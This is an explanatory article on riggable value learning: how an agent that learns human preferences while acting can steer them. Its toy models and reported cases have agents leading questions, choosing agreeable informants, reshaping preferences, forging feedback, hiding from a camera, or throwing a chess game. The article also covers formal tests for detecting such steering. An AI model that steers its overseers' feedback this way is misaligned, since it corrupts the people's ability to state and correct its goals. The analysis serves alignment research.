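# Riggable value learning: when an agent can steer what it learns about people

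## Learning what people want while acting on them

Value learning is an approach in artificial intelligence in which a system works out what goals it should pursue from evidence about people, such as answers to questions, ratings, demonstrations or everyday behaviour. Researchers took it up because writing human preferences directly into a program is very hard, and because people can at least correct a system that is still learning. However, a system that acts among the people it learns about can change the evidence they provide. Some of those changes make its task easier, so it may do better by influencing the evidence than by learning what people want.

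Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, illustrated the flaw with a bot that guards the secret section of an online forum. The bot earns reward for admitting users who have the right to enter, and it judges that right only by whether they type the password, "Fidelio". In the simplest version, the bot waits and checks. If its designers let it send one fixed message asking users for the password, it will look for people to admit, but it still only learns who already knew the password. If they let it send any message, it earns the most reward by telling every user the password, waiting for them to type it, and letting them all in. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) cites the bot to show how small a change can open a learning process to manipulation.

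The password was arguably a poor measure from the start. The forum's owners presumably cared about whom they had authorised, and knowing a password is only a sign of that. A better sign would help, but this one worked well enough until the bot gained the power to produce it, which made it worthless.

### Agents, histories and reward functions

An *agent* is a system that takes *actions* and receives *observations*, turn by turn. Its *history* after $m$ turns, written $h_m$, is the list of $m$ pairs $(a_i, o_i)$, where $o_i$ is the observation that followed action $a_i$. The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing an action after each history. The *environment* is everything the agent interacts with, including people. It determines the probability of each possible next observation, given the history and the latest action. The agent does not know which environment it is in, so it starts with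 a *prior*, the probabilities it assigns to the possible environments before it has observed anything.

A *reward function* assigns a number to each complete history of events, from the first turn to the last, and the agent tries to maximize that number. In ordinary reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward, the designer supplies this function. In value learning, the agent has several candidate reward functions, and a *learning process* uses the history to assign them probabilities. The forum bot has two candidates for each user, one that rewards letting her in and one that does not. When she types "Fidelio", all the probability moves to the first.

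Armstrong and his co-authors score such an agent by the average of the candidates, each weighted by the probability it ends up with. For a complete history $h_n$ the score is

$$\sum_R P(R \mid h_n)\, R(h_n).$$

The history appears twice in this sum. $R(h_n)$ scores the history, and $P(R \mid h_n)$ uses it as evidence for how probable each reward function is. The agent's own actions are part of the history, so they affect both terms. The agent can therefore raise its score by doing well on the reward function that the evidence favours, or by producing evidence for one that is easy to do well on.

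This notion of a learning process is deliberately very loose. *Learning and manipulating learning*, a 2020 post that introduces the paper to a wider audience, gives the example of an agent that will look at a coin later and take its reward function from whichever side is up. The agent may turn the coin over before looking. This still formally counts as learning, because the agent has a prior and a rule for updating on what it sees.

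### Learning first, or learning on the job

Usually, people first give ratings or demonstrations, and a program fits a reward function to them. The designers then freeze that function and train an agent to maximise it, so people have already given their answers by the time the agent could gain from influencing them. In an example from Armstrong and his co-authors, an agent told to maximise the reward function that someone wrote in an envelope an hour ago can't change that function. If the agent is instead told to maximise whatever reward function the envelope will contain in an hour, it can write the note itself.

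People want to avoid freezing the reward function because doing so leaves its loopholes in place. Designing a reward function is like designing the scoring rules of a game, in which players look for loopholes. The designer writes down something close to what she wants, the agent finds an unintended way to score highly, she adds a rule to prevent it, and the agent finds another. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives three reasons to expect better results from an agent that keeps learning its reward function as it works. The designer can react to what she sees the agent doing, the agent can ask about outcomes it is unsure of, and it can pick up further clues about her wishes from its surroundings. All three can help in cases that nobody anticipated.

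When an agent maximises its reward function while still learning it, some of the person's feedback is yet to come, and that feedback becomes an optimisation "target", as Armstrong and colleagues put it. Suppose a robot finds rocks easier to collect than diamonds, and its user will say tomorrow which of the two she wants. If the robot can predict how she will answer differently worded questions, its choice of wording affects its reward, just as picking up a rock does. It needs no separate drive to deceive her, because the planning that finds the shortest route to the rocks will also find the question most likely to make her choose them.

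In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2019) describe the choice as between two kinds of failure. In reward gaming, the agent exploits a mistake in a reward function without changing the function. In reward tampering, it changes the process that determines the reward. Continuous feedback is a promising remedy for gaming, since the user can object whenever she sees the agent rewarded for a bad strategy. But it also gives the agent a reason to influence her feedback, or to stop her from giving any so that it can keep exploiting the mistake. This trade-off looks hard to avoid. Armstrong and his co-authors expect that almost any learning process that people can modify while it runs will be "riggable", meaning that the agent can push it towards a result of its choosing. Many practical systems fall between the two designs, such as language models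 whose developers collect new ratings for each round of training.

Fixing the reward function in advance does not make the person safe from manipulation either. A commenter on *Learning and manipulating learning* imagines an agent that is certain from the outset that its reward function is how much its human teacher smiles. The agent has no reason to interfere with learning, since it has nothing left to learn, but it has a strong reason to give the teacher a drug that makes people smile. This kind of manipulation comes from a bad objective, which an agent that learns while acting can also have. Learning while acting adds a motive to manipulate people to influence what they teach it.

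### The report, the selection and the preferences

*Steering* means acting to change what will be learned about a person because the change benefits the agent. An agent can steer by influencing what the person reports, which evidence is selected, or the person's preferences themselves.

Steering what people report is familiar from everyday life. A waiter who asks "Everything was wonderful, I hope?" while holding out the bill will hear a yes from people who found the fish dry. Their answer is wrong, but their opinion of the fish hasn't changed. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, lists ways an agent that learns by asking questions could steer the answers. It could use leading or ambiguous wording, or wait until the respondent is tired. In extreme cases it could bribe or threaten people, or take over the communication channel and feed itself the answers.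 Everitt and Hutter's rock-collecting robot assures its user that people who ask for rocks will enjoy every comfort in the afterlife.

Reports can also go wrong when the system is much less cunning. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which collects cases of AI systems finding unintended solutions, describes a 2017 experiment in which researchers inferred a reward function from the judgements of people watching a robot claw. The people saw the scene from a single angle, and the claw learned to place itself between the camera and the object, where it appeared to be grasping the object although it had not learned to handle it. The people still wanted a real grasp and believed they were seeing one. The system started from random movements and improved on whatever the people approved, so it could find this position without any model of what they could see. The case is good evidence that pressure on the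 report can arise in an ordinary training set-up, though it is weak evidence about scheming.

An agent can steer what it learns by choosing whom to ask, even if every answer is honest. A child who wants a second ice cream does this by asking the parent more likely to say yes. In an example from Armstrong and his co-authors, a child is unsure whether to become a banker or a doctor and will treat the first parent's answer as final. Banking is easier to succeed in, so it is worth 10 points and medicine only 1. If the mother would say banker and the father doctor, the child can pick its own career by picking which parent to ask. In the online post *cake or death toy model for corrigibility*, a hundred people called Harry would tell the agent that baking cakes is right, and one person called Gertrude would tell it that causing deaths is right. If the agent finds deaths easier to produce, it gains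 by seeking out Gertrude.

An agent can also steer what it learns by choosing which question to ask, just as it can by choosing whom to ask, or by not asking at all. Many people who would divert a train to save several others, killing one person, would refuse to push somebody in front of it. Armstrong points out that an agent that generalises from simple examples could ask about whichever case leads to the general rule it prefers. *Proper value learning through indifference*, a post on the same problem, says that even the order in which the agent processes its evidence may affect the result. It adds that programmers would find this hard to detect, because a capable system may predict the effects of its own updating better than they do.

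An agent can change people's preferences, so that even sincere answers from a fair sample reflect its influence. A café could sweeten its coffee slightly every month until its regulars find the original recipe bitter. If asked, they would truthfully say they like it sweet. Everitt and Hutter give the example of a social network that maximises reactions such as "likes". A user arrives hoping to find things she likes, and the network gradually wears down her judgement until she likes what it shows her. They mark this example "possibly real", while most of those near it on their list are hypothetical, including a drug that leaves people happy and inclined to approve of anything. Recommender systems are where researchers have looked hardest for such changes.

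The three differ in how an outsider could catch them. An outsider can detect a false report by asking the same person a neutral question, and a skewed selection by asking other people or asking about other cases. Neither method helps much once the agent has changed the person's preferences, because the person will sincerely confirm what the agent has learned whenever asked. Simply forbidding all influence on preferences isn't a solution either, since teachers and friends also change what people like, and mostly nobody minds.

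### The problem in 2015

Daniel Dewey proposed in 2011 that agents should learn their values. Armstrong's 2015 paper was, as far as he knew, the first formal treatment of what could go wrong when they do. He starts from the idea that learning values differs from learning facts, because the agent already has values while it learns new ones. It must start with some, since a system with no values would have no reason to do anything, including learn. Its current values therefore affect how willing it is to learn others. Armstrong notes that the conflict between keeping current values and learning new ones is sharpest when the agent has to learn while acting, because its current values guide everything it does in the meantime.

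His worked example takes its name from an Eddie Izzard sketch about cake or death. An earlier forum post, *Cake, or death!*, had gone through it informally. An agent gives equal probability to two reward functions, one that counts cakes baked and one that counts deaths caused. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths. Before choosing, it can ask its programmer which reward function is right, without penalty, and it will then act on the answer.

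Suppose the agent judges its future conduct by its present, divided values. A cake is then worth half a point and three deaths are worth one and a half. If the agent asks, it expects to end up with one or the other, for an average of 1 point. If it does not ask, it goes straight for the three deaths and expects 1.5 points, so it does not ask. In its simplest form, the problem is that an agent about to acquire new values has reason, by its present values, to interfere.

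The obvious fix is to have the agent judge its later actions by the values it will hold then. A cake after the answer "cake" then counts as one full point, and three deaths after the answer "death" count as three points. Asking scores 2 on average and not asking scores 1.5, so the agent asks.

The repair fails once the agent can guess the answer. Suppose it predicts that the programmer will reply "cake". If it asks, it will make one cake and score 1. If it doesn't ask, it stays evenly divided between cake and death and can cause three deaths for a score of 1.5, so it doesn't ask. If cake were the easier option, it would press for an answer, even if it had to give up some reward to get one. A commenter on the post found this puzzling, since an agent that can predict the reply seems to have the information already. It does, but this learning process counts only answers that somebody has actually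 given. Predicting an answer doesn't change which reward function the agent follows, so it can score higher by not asking.

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) extends the problem to agents that infer what is valuable from a reward signal. In its example, a chess-playing agent assigns probability 2/3 to losing being worth −1 and 1/3 to losing being worth +1, while a neutral position is worth 0 either way. If the agent jams its reward sensor at 1 and loses on purpose, only the hypothesis that losing is worth +1 fits the reading. The agent becomes certain of that hypothesis and scores 1, whereas a neutral position would have scored 0.

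By 2019 the same two researchers were calling the wider problem feedback tampering, and they applied the term to agents that keep learning from their users. In one imagined case, a city puts an AI in charge of its water, electricity, traffic and public funding. The AI learns from preferences that residents submit through a website. While testing improvements to the site, it discovers that it can submit unlimited preferences itself, and it soon approves all of its own decisions.

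## How to test whether a learning process can be rigged

An agent can change its estimate of what a user wants by asking her or by typing her answer for her, but only in the second case can it predict which way the estimate will move on average. If a doctor already knows that a blood test will make diabetes look more likely, she should think diabetes more likely now. Her opinion before the test should therefore equal her opinion after it, averaged over the results she might get. This rule is usually called conservation of expected evidence. Honest questions satisfy it, but forged answers violate it because the forger decides which way the average moves. Armstrong and colleagues used the rule to build a test that a designer can carry out on paper.

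### From a table of probabilities to a verdict

The designer starts by writing the learning process as a table. For every complete history $h_n$ and every candidate reward function $R$, the table gives the probability

$$P(R \mid h_n, \rho),$$

where $\rho$ is a label for the process. For the purposes of the test, this table is the whole process. How the software arrives at the numbers does not matter.

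Next she states the agent's prior $\xi$, which assigns a probability $P(\mu \mid \xi)$ to each possible environment $\mu$. Two environments may be identical except for what somebody would say if asked.

She then picks a policy $\pi$ and works out how probable it makes each complete history:

$$P(h_n \mid \pi, \xi) = \sum_{\mu} P(\mu \mid \xi)\, P(h_n \mid \pi, \mu).$$

Each history has an average reward function,

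$$e_\rho(h_n) = \sum_R P(R \mid h_n, \rho)\, R,$$

and the average of these over all histories is the *expected reward function* under that policy. It is a reward function like any other, since one can multiply reward functions by numbers and add them up. A half-and-half mixture of $R_1$ and $R_2$ gives every course of events the average of its two scores. As *Probabilities, weights, sums: pretty much the same for reward functions* explains, an agent that will learn nothing more about which of the two is right has the same goal whether it reads each half as a probability or as a weight.

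Finally she repeats the calculation for the other policies and compares. The process is *unriggable* for the prior $\xi$ if, for every history $h_m$ that the agent might have reached so far,

$$\sum_{h_n} P(h_n \mid h_m, \pi, \xi)\, e_\rho(h_n)$$

is the same under every policy $\pi$. If two policies give different results, the process is *riggable*. She need only try policies that never choose at random, since a random policy gives an average of their results.

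The designer compares reward functions here, rather than the scores the agent would earn from them. A process can therefore be riggable even when the agent has nothing to gain from rigging it, for instance if all the candidates are equally easy to satisfy. She also cannot tell from the agent's behaviour whether the process is riggable. The agent's overall score gives each complete history a single number, and one fixed reward function could assign the same numbers. An agent with that fixed function would act identically but have no learning to rig.

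### Processes that learn a fact

The most natural way to pass the test is to learn about something that the agent cannot change. Suppose the environment settles which reward function is right, or at least how probable each one is. Write $\eta$ for the rule that connects them, so that $P(R \mid \eta, \mu)$ is the probability of $R$ in environment $\mu$. An agent that knew its environment could read these probabilities off directly. An agent that is unsure can weight them by how probable each environment is, given its history. A process is *uninfluenceable* for $\xi$ if some rule $\eta$ reproduces its whole table in this way:

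$$P(R \mid h_n, \rho) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \eta, \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h_n, \xi).$$

The agent's actions still affect which evidence it sees, and so which environment it believes it is in, but they don't affect which reward function goes with the environment it is actually in.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, and the proof is short. Take the probability that the agent ends up with $R$ if it starts from $h_m$ and follows $\pi$, and substitute the definition:

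$$\begin{aligned}
\sum_{h_n} P(R \mid h_n, \rho)\, P(h_n \mid h_m, \pi, \xi)
&= \sum_{h_n} \Big[ \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \eta, \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h_n, \xi) \Big] P(h_n \mid h_m, \pi, \xi) \\
&= \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \eta, \mu) \Big[ \sum_{h_n} P(\mu \mid h_n, \xi)\, P(h_n \mid h_m, \pi, \xi) \Big] \\
&= \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \eta, \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h_m, \xi).
\end{aligned}$$

The last step is conservation of expected evidence, applied to the environment. The agent's future beliefs about which environment it is in, averaged over everything it might see, equal its present belief. This holds for any policy, because the agent chooses its actions from its history alone, so its choices give it no new information about the environment. The final line does not contain $\pi$, so multiplying by $R$ and summing over all reward functions gives an expected reward function that is the same under every policy.

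Neither property guarantees that the agent learns the right thing. If a user's wishes are fixed, an agent that learns them and then maximises the opposite is uninfluenceable. An agent that never learns, like the one that only wants its teacher to smile, is also uninfluenceable.

*Learning and manipulating learning* uses the old puzzle of two guards, one of whom always lies, to separate whether a learning process is accurate from whether it can be rigged. An AI wants to know whether humans prefer cake or death. If it asks a guard at random and takes the answer as final, it will often be wrong, but it has still learned something. If the guard says "cake", either he is truthful and people want cake, or he is a liar and they want death. A more careful AI first works out which guard is truthful and accepts an answer only from him, but it can rig this process. Suppose it is almost sure that the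 red guard is truthful and that he will say "cake", but it would find death easier to maximise. It can walk away before it becomes sure, or gain control of the guard and force him to say "death".

### A child, two parents and three priors

The clearest example of how much depends on the prior is the child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and follows the answer. The child takes one action, asking its mother ($M$) or its father ($F$), and hears one answer, banker ($B$) or doctor ($D$), so there are four possible histories. The banker's reward function $R_B$ has probability 1 after $MB$ or $FB$, and the doctor's reward function $R_D$ has probability 1 after $MD$ or $FD$. There are also four environments, $\mu_{BB}$, $\mu_{BD}$, $\mu_{DB}$ and $\mu_{DD}$, where the first letter is the answer the mother would give and the second is the father's. Throughout the example,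 the learning process stays the same and only the child's beliefs about its parents change.

Suppose first that the parents always agree, so that the prior $\xi_1$ gives probability 1/2 to each of $\mu_{BB}$ and $\mu_{DD}$. Each parent says "banker" with probability 1/2, so the expected reward function is $\tfrac12 R_B + \tfrac12 R_D$ whichever parent the child asks. The process is also uninfluenceable, because asking either parent reveals the opinion they share. To show this formally, let $\eta$ assign $R_B$ to $\mu_{BB}$ and $R_D$ to $\mu_{DD}$. If the child hears "banker" from its mother, it knows it is in $\mu_{BB}$, so $R_B$ is certain, as the table requires. The other three histories work the same way.

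Now let the prior $\xi_2$ give probability 1/4 to each of the four environments. The mother says "banker" in $\mu_{BB}$ and $\mu_{BD}$, and the father says it in $\mu_{BB}$ and $\mu_{DB}$, so each parent says it with probability 1/2. The expected reward function is again $\tfrac12 R_B + \tfrac12 R_D$ under both policies. The child has nothing left to do after the answer, so we only need to check the moment before asking. The process is therefore unriggable.

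It is not uninfluenceable, however. Suppose some rule $\eta$ did reproduce the table. After $MB$, the environments $\mu_{BB}$ and $\mu_{BD}$ are equally likely and $R_B$ is certain, so

$$\tfrac12 P(R_B \mid \eta, \mu_{BB}) + \tfrac12 P(R_B \mid \eta, \mu_{BD}) = 1.$$

Probabilities cannot exceed 1, so both must equal 1, and in particular $P(R_B \mid \eta, \mu_{BD}) = 1$. After $FD$, the environments $\mu_{BD}$ and $\mu_{DD}$ are equally likely and $R_D$ is certain. By the same reasoning, $P(R_D \mid \eta, \mu_{BD}) = 1$, so $P(R_B \mid \eta, \mu_{BD}) = 0$. This contradicts the first result, so no such rule exists. When the mother would say banker and the father doctor, there is no fact about which career is right until the child picks a parent to ask.

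Finally, let the prior $\xi_3$ put all its probability on $\mu_{BD}$. Asking the mother then leads to $R_B$ for certain and asking the father leads to $R_D$ for certain, so the process is riggable.

| Prior | Probability of $\mu_{BB}$, $\mu_{BD}$, $\mu_{DB}$, $\mu_{DD}$ | Expected reward function, asking mother | Expected reward function, asking father | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\xi_1$ | 1/2, 0, 0, 1/2 | $\tfrac12 R_B + \tfrac12 R_D$ | $\tfrac12 R_B + \tfrac12 R_D$ | Uninfluenceable |
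| $\xi_2$ | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | $\tfrac12 R_B + \tfrac12 R_D$ | $\tfrac12 R_B + \tfrac12 R_D$ | Unriggable but influenceable |
| $\xi_3$ | 0, 1, 0, 0 | $R_B$ | $R_D$ | Riggable |

Most priors fall between these. The mother's chance of saying "banker" exceeds the father's by $P(\mu_{BD}) - P(\mu_{DB})$, so the process is unriggable only when those two environments are equally likely. Suppose the child gives them probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2 and splits the rest equally between the other two. Asking the mother then leads to banking with probability 0.55, and asking the father with probability 0.45. If banking earns 10 points and medicine earns 1, the child expects 5.95 points from asking its mother and 5.05 from asking its father, so it has a reason to ask her regardless of whose advice is better.

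The result of the test therefore depends on the process, the prior and the available actions. In the gridworld experiments by Armstrong and his co-authors, the child could also ask nobody and stay undecided, which made the process riggable even when both parents were certain to say "doctor". If a designer states an unrealistic prior, a process can pass the test even though the agent can influence it in practice. A commenter on *Learning and manipulating learning* worries that an agent whose prior rules out an influence it really has may behave unsafely or very inefficiently.

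Rules that look harmless can fail too. Rohin Shah, who summarised the work for the Alignment Newsletter in 2020, imagines a robot that infers which fruit Alice prefers from which fruit she eats. Suppose it starts out thinking she is equally likely to prefer apples or bananas. If it leaves both on the table, it expects to conclude half the time that she prefers apples. If it throws the bananas away, she eats an apple and it always concludes that she prefers apples. Apples are easier to grasp, so it throws the bananas away. In Shah's example Alice does prefer apples, so the robot's conclusion is correct, but it would have concluded the same thing if she preferred bananas. Shah thought most reward-learning set-ups of the time would have this problem if their agents were powerful enough.

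### Checking one step at a time

Comparing whole policies quickly becomes unmanageable. With two actions, two possible observations and five turns, there are over two billion policies that never choose at random. Fortunately the designer can compare single actions instead. For an unriggable process, every policy gives the same expected reward function from a partial history $h_m$ onwards, so one can write it as $e_\rho(h_m, \xi)$ without naming a policy. It then satisfies

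$$\sum_{o} P(o \mid h_m a, \xi)\; e_\rho(h_m a o, \xi) = e_\rho(h_m, \xi) \quad \text{for every action } a.$$

In words, whatever the agent does next, its expected reward function will on average stay the same. Such a quantity is called a *martingale*. The standard example is a gambler's money in a fair game, which can rise or fall with each bet but on average doesn't change. The designer checks for this property by working backwards from the last turn. At each partial history, she averages over the possible observations for each action, confirms that all actions give the same result, and carries that result back one turn. In the five-turn case, she has to check 341 partial histories.

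Suppose a coin has been tossed but the agent has not yet seen it. Heads will give the agent one reward function and tails another. If the agent looks, it will become certain of one or the other, with equal chances. If it does not look, it gives each a probability of one half. Its average belief is the same in both cases, so the condition lets it learn as much or as little as it likes. If it sets the coin to heads, its average belief shifts entirely to the heads reward function, which the condition forbids.

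The words "for every action" are essential. An agent that has firmly decided to set the coin to heads can assign heads a probability of 1 from the start, so its beliefs never drift. It is still rigging the result, because a different plan would have given it different beliefs.

Researchers already run a related check on language models. In *Martingale Score*, He, Shirado and colleagues (2025) had models reason about forecasting questions, contested opinions from the online forum r/ChangeMyView, and whether a conference would accept a given paper. Another model rated, on a scale from 0 to 1, how strongly each model expressed its belief at the start and end of its reasoning. The researchers then fitted a straight line to predict the change in belief from the starting belief. The slope should be zero for a model that responds only to new evidence. They found positive slopes across models, subjects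 and prompts, meaning that models tended to move further in the direction they already leaned. Higher slopes went with less accurate forecasts.

*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) fits the same kind of line to agents that make a series of decisions, and interprets a negative slope as over-reaction to new results. Both checks detect bad updating, but they would miss an agent that steers its evidence and correctly predicts the outcome. To detect that, a tester would have to start the agent from the same belief several times, have it take different actions, and compare where its beliefs end up on average.

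### Losing at chess on purpose

Even a process that passes the test for every action may leave room for manipulation. In another example from Armstrong and colleagues, an agent is about to play chess, and a coin toss will decide its side. On heads it plays white, and its reward function $R_W$ gives 1 point if white wins. On tails it plays black, and its reward function is $1 - R_W$. Before the toss, the agent may do nothing, or it may swap the two reward functions without changing the sides.

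The agent will end up with $R_W$ on heads if it does nothing and on tails if it swaps. Both outcomes have probability 1/2, so the expected reward function is the same either way and the process is unriggable. But after a swap the agent earns its point when its own side loses, and it is much easier to lose a game of chess on purpose than to win one. The agent will therefore always swap and then try to lose, although its designers wanted it to try to win with whichever side it got.

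The test misses this because it compares averages. The swap changes the agent's goal for each result of the toss, and the two changes cancel out. Ryan Carey, commenting on *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* (Armstrong, 2020), suggests an analogy with medical trials. A drug that helps half of its patients and harms the other half equally has an average effect of zero, although it affects every patient. He tentatively reads an unriggable process as one where the agent's decision has no average effect on the reward function, and an uninfluenceable process as one where it has no effect in any individual case.

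Shah gives a more everyday version in the Alignment Newsletter. A student, Sandra, has to find out from her teacher when a project is due. If she asks, "Is the project due next week, or the week after?", she makes an early deadline less likely, which is ordinary rigging. Suppose instead that she manipulates the teacher into setting early deadlines for easy projects and late ones for hard projects, without changing the overall mix of early and late. This passes the test, even though it makes her life easier. Shah thought it would probably count as uninfluenceable too, depending on the details of the formalisation. It seems to fail the definition above, because the same teacher with the same project would give one deadline to an honest question and another to a manipulative one, which is the same contradiction that arose for parents who disagree.

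### How far an unriggable process is from an uninfluenceable one

Given examples like these, it is surprising that the two properties are nearly equivalent on paper. Theorem 4 of *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* is a partial converse to the earlier proof. Let $\rho$ be unriggable for a prior $\xi$. Then there is another process $\rho'$, with another set of environments and a prior $\xi'$ over them, such that:

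- both priors predict the same observations, so $P(o \mid h_m a, \xi) = P(o \mid h_m a, \xi')$ for every history, action and observation;
- both processes have the same expected reward function after every complete history, so $e_\rho(h_n) = e_{\rho'}(h_n)$;
- $\rho'$ is uninfluenceable for $\xi'$.

An agent's score depends only on the predictions and the expected reward functions, so the best policy is the same for both processes. The new environments can always be the full set of deterministic ones, in which each observation is determined by what came before. The only uncertainty is then about which environment the agent is in. *Counterfactual equivalence for POMDPs, and underlying deterministic environments* (Armstrong, 2018) had already shown that a partly hidden environment can be redescribed in this way, over any finite number of turns, without the agent being able to tell the difference.

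Parents who answer independently, as under $\xi_2$, show how the construction works. Let $X_{BB}$ be the reward function that goes with environment $\mu_{BB}$, and so on for the others. Each answer leaves the child with two equally likely environments, and their average has to match what the child was told:

$$\tfrac12(X_{BB} + X_{BD}) = R_B, \qquad \tfrac12(X_{BB} + X_{DB}) = R_B,$$
$$\tfrac12(X_{DB} + X_{DD}) = R_D, \qquad \tfrac12(X_{BD} + X_{DD}) = R_D.$$

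If every $X$ has to be $R_B$, $R_D$ or a gamble between them, these equations have no solution, as the earlier contradiction showed. If an $X$ can be any reward function at all, they have many. One can pick any reward function $T$ for both cases of disagreement, and then $X_{BB} = 2R_B - T$ and $X_{DD} = 2R_D - T$. Armstrong and his co-authors take $T$ to be the even mixture $\tfrac12 R_B + \tfrac12 R_D$, which gives

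$$X_{BB} = \tfrac32 R_B - \tfrac12 R_D, \qquad X_{DD} = \tfrac32 R_D - \tfrac12 R_B.$$

The theorem's solutions can give the right averages without being plausible accounts of what the parents want. In one, when both parents favour banking, the child's supposed true goal is to score one and a half times as much for banking and to lose half of whatever it would have scored as a doctor. Neither parent said anything like this. Another solution, in the paper's appendix, sets $T$ to zero, so the child's rewards double if the parents agree and are zero if they disagree.

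Changing the child's beliefs instead avoids the odd mixtures. The child can ask only one question, and either parent will say "banker" half the time, whether the two answer independently or always agree. The priors $\xi_1$ and $\xi_2$ therefore predict exactly the same observations, and for $\xi_1$ the process is uninfluenceable with the ordinary reward functions. But a child with prior $\xi_1$ falsely believes that the parents never disagree.

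That way out depends on the child never seeing both answers. Suppose the parents write down their answers, the child chooses which parent to follow, and then it reads both notes. If its mother wrote "banker" and its father wrote "doctor", the right career in that environment still depends on whom it chose. The theorem still holds, but only by including twelve impossible environments, in which the child's choice changes what its parents have already written. Each of the two choices can lead to any of four pairs of notes, which makes sixteen environments, and only four have the same notes either way. The construction gives all sixteen equal probability, and the impossible ones cancel out in the predictions.

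Suppose we redescribe the chess agent in a similar way, so that the environment settles in advance which colour should win, and the swap changes how the coin lands rather than the goal. The agent would make the same observations with the same probabilities, but its learning process would now be uninfluenceable. It would still choose the swap, because the swap puts it on the side that is supposed to lose. So a proof that a process is uninfluenceable is reassuring only to the extent that the environments it assumes are believable.

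### What happens when the agent learns more

Armstrong argued in 2021 that processes in the gap between the two properties are unstable, because true information about the environment tends to make them riggable. The child whose parents answer independently is in the gap only as long as it thinks $\mu_{BD}$ and $\mu_{DB}$ are exactly equally likely. Suppose it finds its mother's diary before asking, and now thinks she will say "banker" with probability 0.9, while the probability for its father remains 0.5. Asking her is worth 9.1 points and asking him 5.5, so the child has a strong reason to ask her. Strictly, if the child could find the diary, the process was riggable all along, since the definition applies after every history the child could reach. A process of this kind is therefore unriggable only if the agent can never get such information, or if each new piece happens to leave the two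 probabilities equal.

Uninfluenceable processes do not depend on this luck. Armstrong imagines a ghost that has its own opinion about the child's career and possesses whichever parent the child asks. Each parent is as likely to say "banker" as before, so a child with one question could not tell this household from the original one. But if the child found the ghost's diary, the child's expectations about both parents' answers would change by the same amount, and the child would still have no reason to prefer asking one of them. Parents who had agreed on an answer beforehand would have the same effect, because both answers would again have a single cause that the child cannot affect.

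After a process passes, a designer can make the test stricter by supposing that the agent has learned some further true fact and running the comparison again. The chess agent fails once it knows that the coin is slightly weighted. If heads has probability 0.6, the agent ends up with $R_W$ with probability 0.6 by doing nothing and 0.4 by swapping. A process is uninfluenceable if it passes no matter which true facts the agent learns.

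With real people, the single cause would have to be a preference that the person already has. It is plausible that people have such preferences about many everyday matters, such as whether they are enjoying their afternoon, but much less plausible that they have them about how the world should be in a hundred years. Most people have never worked that out, and they may only do so by discussing it, perhaps with the agent itself. Until then, an uninfluenceable process may have no settled preference to discover.

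## What an agent does when its learning process can be rigged

An agent that can rig its learning process will often give up reward to do so. It may even choose an action that is worse under every reward function it is considering. How much it will give up depends on how it scores its plans.

### The value of a learning process

While the agent is still choosing, it doesn't know which complete history will come about, so it averages its score over all the histories that a policy could lead to. Armstrong and colleagues call the result the *value* of the policy $\pi$:

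$$V(h_m, \rho, \pi, \xi) = \sum_{h_n} P(h_n \mid h_m, \pi, \xi) \sum_R P(R \mid h_n, \rho)\, R(h_n).$$

This is the reward the agent expects under whichever function it finally learns.

For the child choosing a career, banking is worth 10 points and medicine 1, whatever else happens. Let $p$ be the probability that the child ends up with the banker's reward function. The value of its policy is then

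$$10p + 1(1 - p) = 1 + 9p,$$

so the child can only do better by raising $p$. Raising it from 0 to 1 is worth 9 points, and the child will accept any cost below that. Nothing in the formula depends on why $p$ is high.

The formula also applies the final reward function to the whole history, including actions the agent took before learning it. A student marked this way could write an essay on a topic she likes, then persuade her teacher to set that topic so that the essay counts, even though it is no better than before.

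### An action that is worse whatever the goal

Suppose the child knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father will say "doctor". Suppose also that asking the mother now reduces the child's reward by 1 point under both reward functions, perhaps because she lives further away.

| Action | Reward under $R_B$ | Reward under $R_D$ | Function the child learns | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 | $R_B$ | 9 |
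| Ask the father | 10 | 1 | $R_D$ | 1 |

Asking the father is better by 1 point whether banking or medicine is right. The child still asks its mother because it compares 9 with 1, and never compares the two actions under the same reward function.

This can happen even if the child is uncertain of the answers. Going to its mother loses it 1 point but could gain it 9, so it will go to her as long as she is at least about 11 percentage points more likely than its father to say "banker".

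An earlier post, *Why we want unbiased learning processes*, gave a simpler version in which the agent acts only once and its action directly determines which reward function is right. A commenter who found the result strange tried to restate it without mathematics: an agent can give a person heroin, or first ask whether the person wants it. The designers have made sure that asking always scores 2 points more than not asking. If the agent gives the heroin, it sees a look of ecstasy and learns that giving heroin is worth 5 and asking is worth 7. If it asks, the person says no, and it learns that giving heroin is worth −1 and asking is worth 1. The agent therefore gives the heroin without asking, for 5 points instead of 1. The designers' precaution fails because it only ranks the two actions under each reward function, and the agent's choice also determines which function applies.

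Rohin Shah describes a less drastic case in the Alignment Newsletter. Sandra, the student who doesn't know when her project is due, would do best to start today, whatever the deadline is. But if she can manipulate her teacher into setting a later one, she will spend today doing that, and so lose a day of work under every deadline she might have been given. Shah thinks this happens because training changes the agent's actions but not its rule for updating, so the agent learns to exploit the rule.

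Armstrong and colleagues call this behaviour *sacrificing reward with certainty*. A policy $\pi'$ sacrifices reward with certainty to another policy $\pi$, from the history $h_m$ onwards, if

$$R(h_n) > R(h'_n)$$

for every complete history $h_n$ that could follow under $\pi$, every complete history $h'_n$ that could follow under $\pi'$, and every reward function $R$ to which the learning process could give some probability. In other words, the worst result of $\pi$ is better than the best result of $\pi'$, whichever reward function is right.

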